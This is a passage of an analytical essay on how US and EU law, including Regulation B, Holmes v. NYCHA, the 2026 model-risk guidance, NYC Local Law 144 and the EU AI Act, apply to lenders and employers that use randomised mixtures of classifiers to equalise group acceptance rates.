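Claimants often try to prove disparate treatment by finding a similar person from another group who got a better result. A mixture makes such people easy to find. If a refused applicant has an acceptance probability of 1/3 and finds ten people in the other group with the same record, the lender almost certainly accepted at least one of them, even if it never considered anyone's group.

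One favourable comparison therefore proves very little, but the lender still has to explain it. Without a record of the random draw that selected the classifier, a judge or jury may suspect that the lender made up the explanation afterwards.

Regulation B requires lenders to keep the information they used to evaluate a consumer's application for 25 months after telling her the result. The 2026 rule didn't change this requirement. A random number used in the decision seems to count as such information, although the regulation doesn't mention random numbers. Because applicants generally have five years to sue under ECOA, the lender would be wise to keep the number for at least that long, along with the commitment that shows nobody chose it.

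### May a public body decide by lot?

The law sometimes allows selection by lottery. Congress created the US visa lottery, and some school districts allocate places by lot. In *Holmes v. New York City Housing Authority* (1968), a federal appeals court said that a housing authority must choose among applicants by ascertainable standards, but that if many are equally qualified, it may use a reasonable method such as a lottery or the order of application.

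*Holmes* supports drawing lots to break ties for something scarce, but a mixture also draws lots between people whose claims aren't equal. In the lender's example, among the 200 applicants on whom h₁ and h₂ disagree, those with the lower chance of a loan are more likely to repay. A public lender would have to argue that group parity justifies the draw, an argument *Holmes* doesn't address. A benefits office that owes a payment to everyone who qualifies would find a lottery even harder to defend, because it would deny some people a payment they are legally entitled to.

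Courts are least likely to accept chance in decisions about liberty. In 1982 a New York judge, Alan Friess, tossed a coin to choose between a 20-day and a 30-day jail sentence, and the state later barred him from judicial office, partly for this. A bail algorithm that chose at random would probably be no more acceptable, but there seems to be no court ruling on one.

### Expected rates or actual decisions?

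The reduction equalizes acceptance rates on average over the random draws, whereas discrimination claims are usually about the decisions applicants actually received. The difference hardly matters for a large lender that draws separately for each person. With 500 applicants per group and equal expected rates, the draws would almost never push the ratio of acceptance rates below 0.8.

The draw matters much more in small samples. If each group has 50 applicants and the draw decides the outcome for 10 of them, the ratio would fall below 0.8 by chance about one time in ten. Courts often ask whether a disparity is statistically significant, which should protect the lender from most of these false alarms. The expected rates are then useful evidence because they show that the lender's rule did not cause the disparity.

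The argument is much weaker if the lender drew once, got h₁, and used it for every decision afterward. A court would probably look at those decisions and give little weight to the probabilities before the draw. No statute or regulation discussed here specifies which rates to use.

### What do US bank regulators expect?

On April 17, 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because of a faulty model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

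The guidance excludes generative AI but covers ordinary statistical models, so it applies to a mixture of credit classifiers. It doesn't mention randomised decisions. Its general advice still has some specific consequences for a mixture:

- Banks usually validate a model before its first use. For a mixture, this should include the live service and its random numbers, because a fixed seed can turn the mixture into a rule that nobody tested.
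- An effective inventory contains enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all models together. The bank should list the components and weights as well as the mixture, since components trained on the same data can share the same faults.
- Independent experts should be able to challenge the model and get it changed. They would need to know why the bank accepts a higher error rate and how many people's decisions depend on chance.
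- The same principles apply to models from vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. A bank that sees only yes or no can't easily check a mixture, so it should ask for f(x) or the components.

The guidance also recommends comparing a model's predictions with what later happens, and a mixture helps with this. With h₁ alone, the lender would refuse all of the 100 people a week whom only h₂ accepts, so it would never learn whether they would have repaid. The mixture accepts about 67 of them, chosen at random, and about 33 of the 100 whom only h₁ accepts. The lender can therefore estimate the repayment rates of both sets without selection bias, although it still learns nothing about the 600 people whom both classifiers refuse.

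### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 applies to automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool within the year before using it, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group rate. The law defines groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

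The city's rules generally call for data from the tool's past use, so the audit of a mixture would normally measure actual decisions. Combining sex with race creates small groups, and their ratios may change noticeably from one set of draws to another. An employer could publish the expected ratios next to the required ones to show how much of a difference comes from chance. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply and still have a large gap.

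### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties for credit-scoring and hiring systems apply from December 2, 2027, after the 2026 postponement. Several would affect how a lender builds and runs a mixture, though none is specific to mixtures.

| Duty | What the Act requires | What a mixture would need |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The system records events automatically, and the logs are generally kept for at least six months | The version, each component's answer, f(x) and the random number |
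| Human oversight (Article 14) | Overseers can interpret the output, override it and stop the system | A screen that shows whether the draw affected the answer |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | The provider states the system's accuracy, which must be appropriate and consistent over its life | The average error rate and how much it varies |

If the lender draws a classifier for each applicant, its error rate on 1,000 people will usually be within 1.3 percentage points of the 14% average. If it draws one each week, the error rate will be about 10% in some weeks and 16% in others, so a single average would mislead a user.

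Article 15 also requires resilience against errors, faults and "inconsistencies". Someone might argue that giving identical applicants different answers is an inconsistency. The lender could reply that the passage is about malfunctions, and that a mixture working as designed has stable accuracy even though its individual answers vary. The lender's reading seems more natural, but no court has yet decided the point.

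Human oversight may be harder to reconcile with parity. A loan officer who sees that an applicant was rejected only because of the random draw may want to accept her. If officers accept every such applicant, the gap in acceptance rates rises to 6 points in favour of group 1, as it does when people can reapply without limit. The lender has to let officers correct mistakes, so it should log their overrides and check how these affect each group's acceptance rate.
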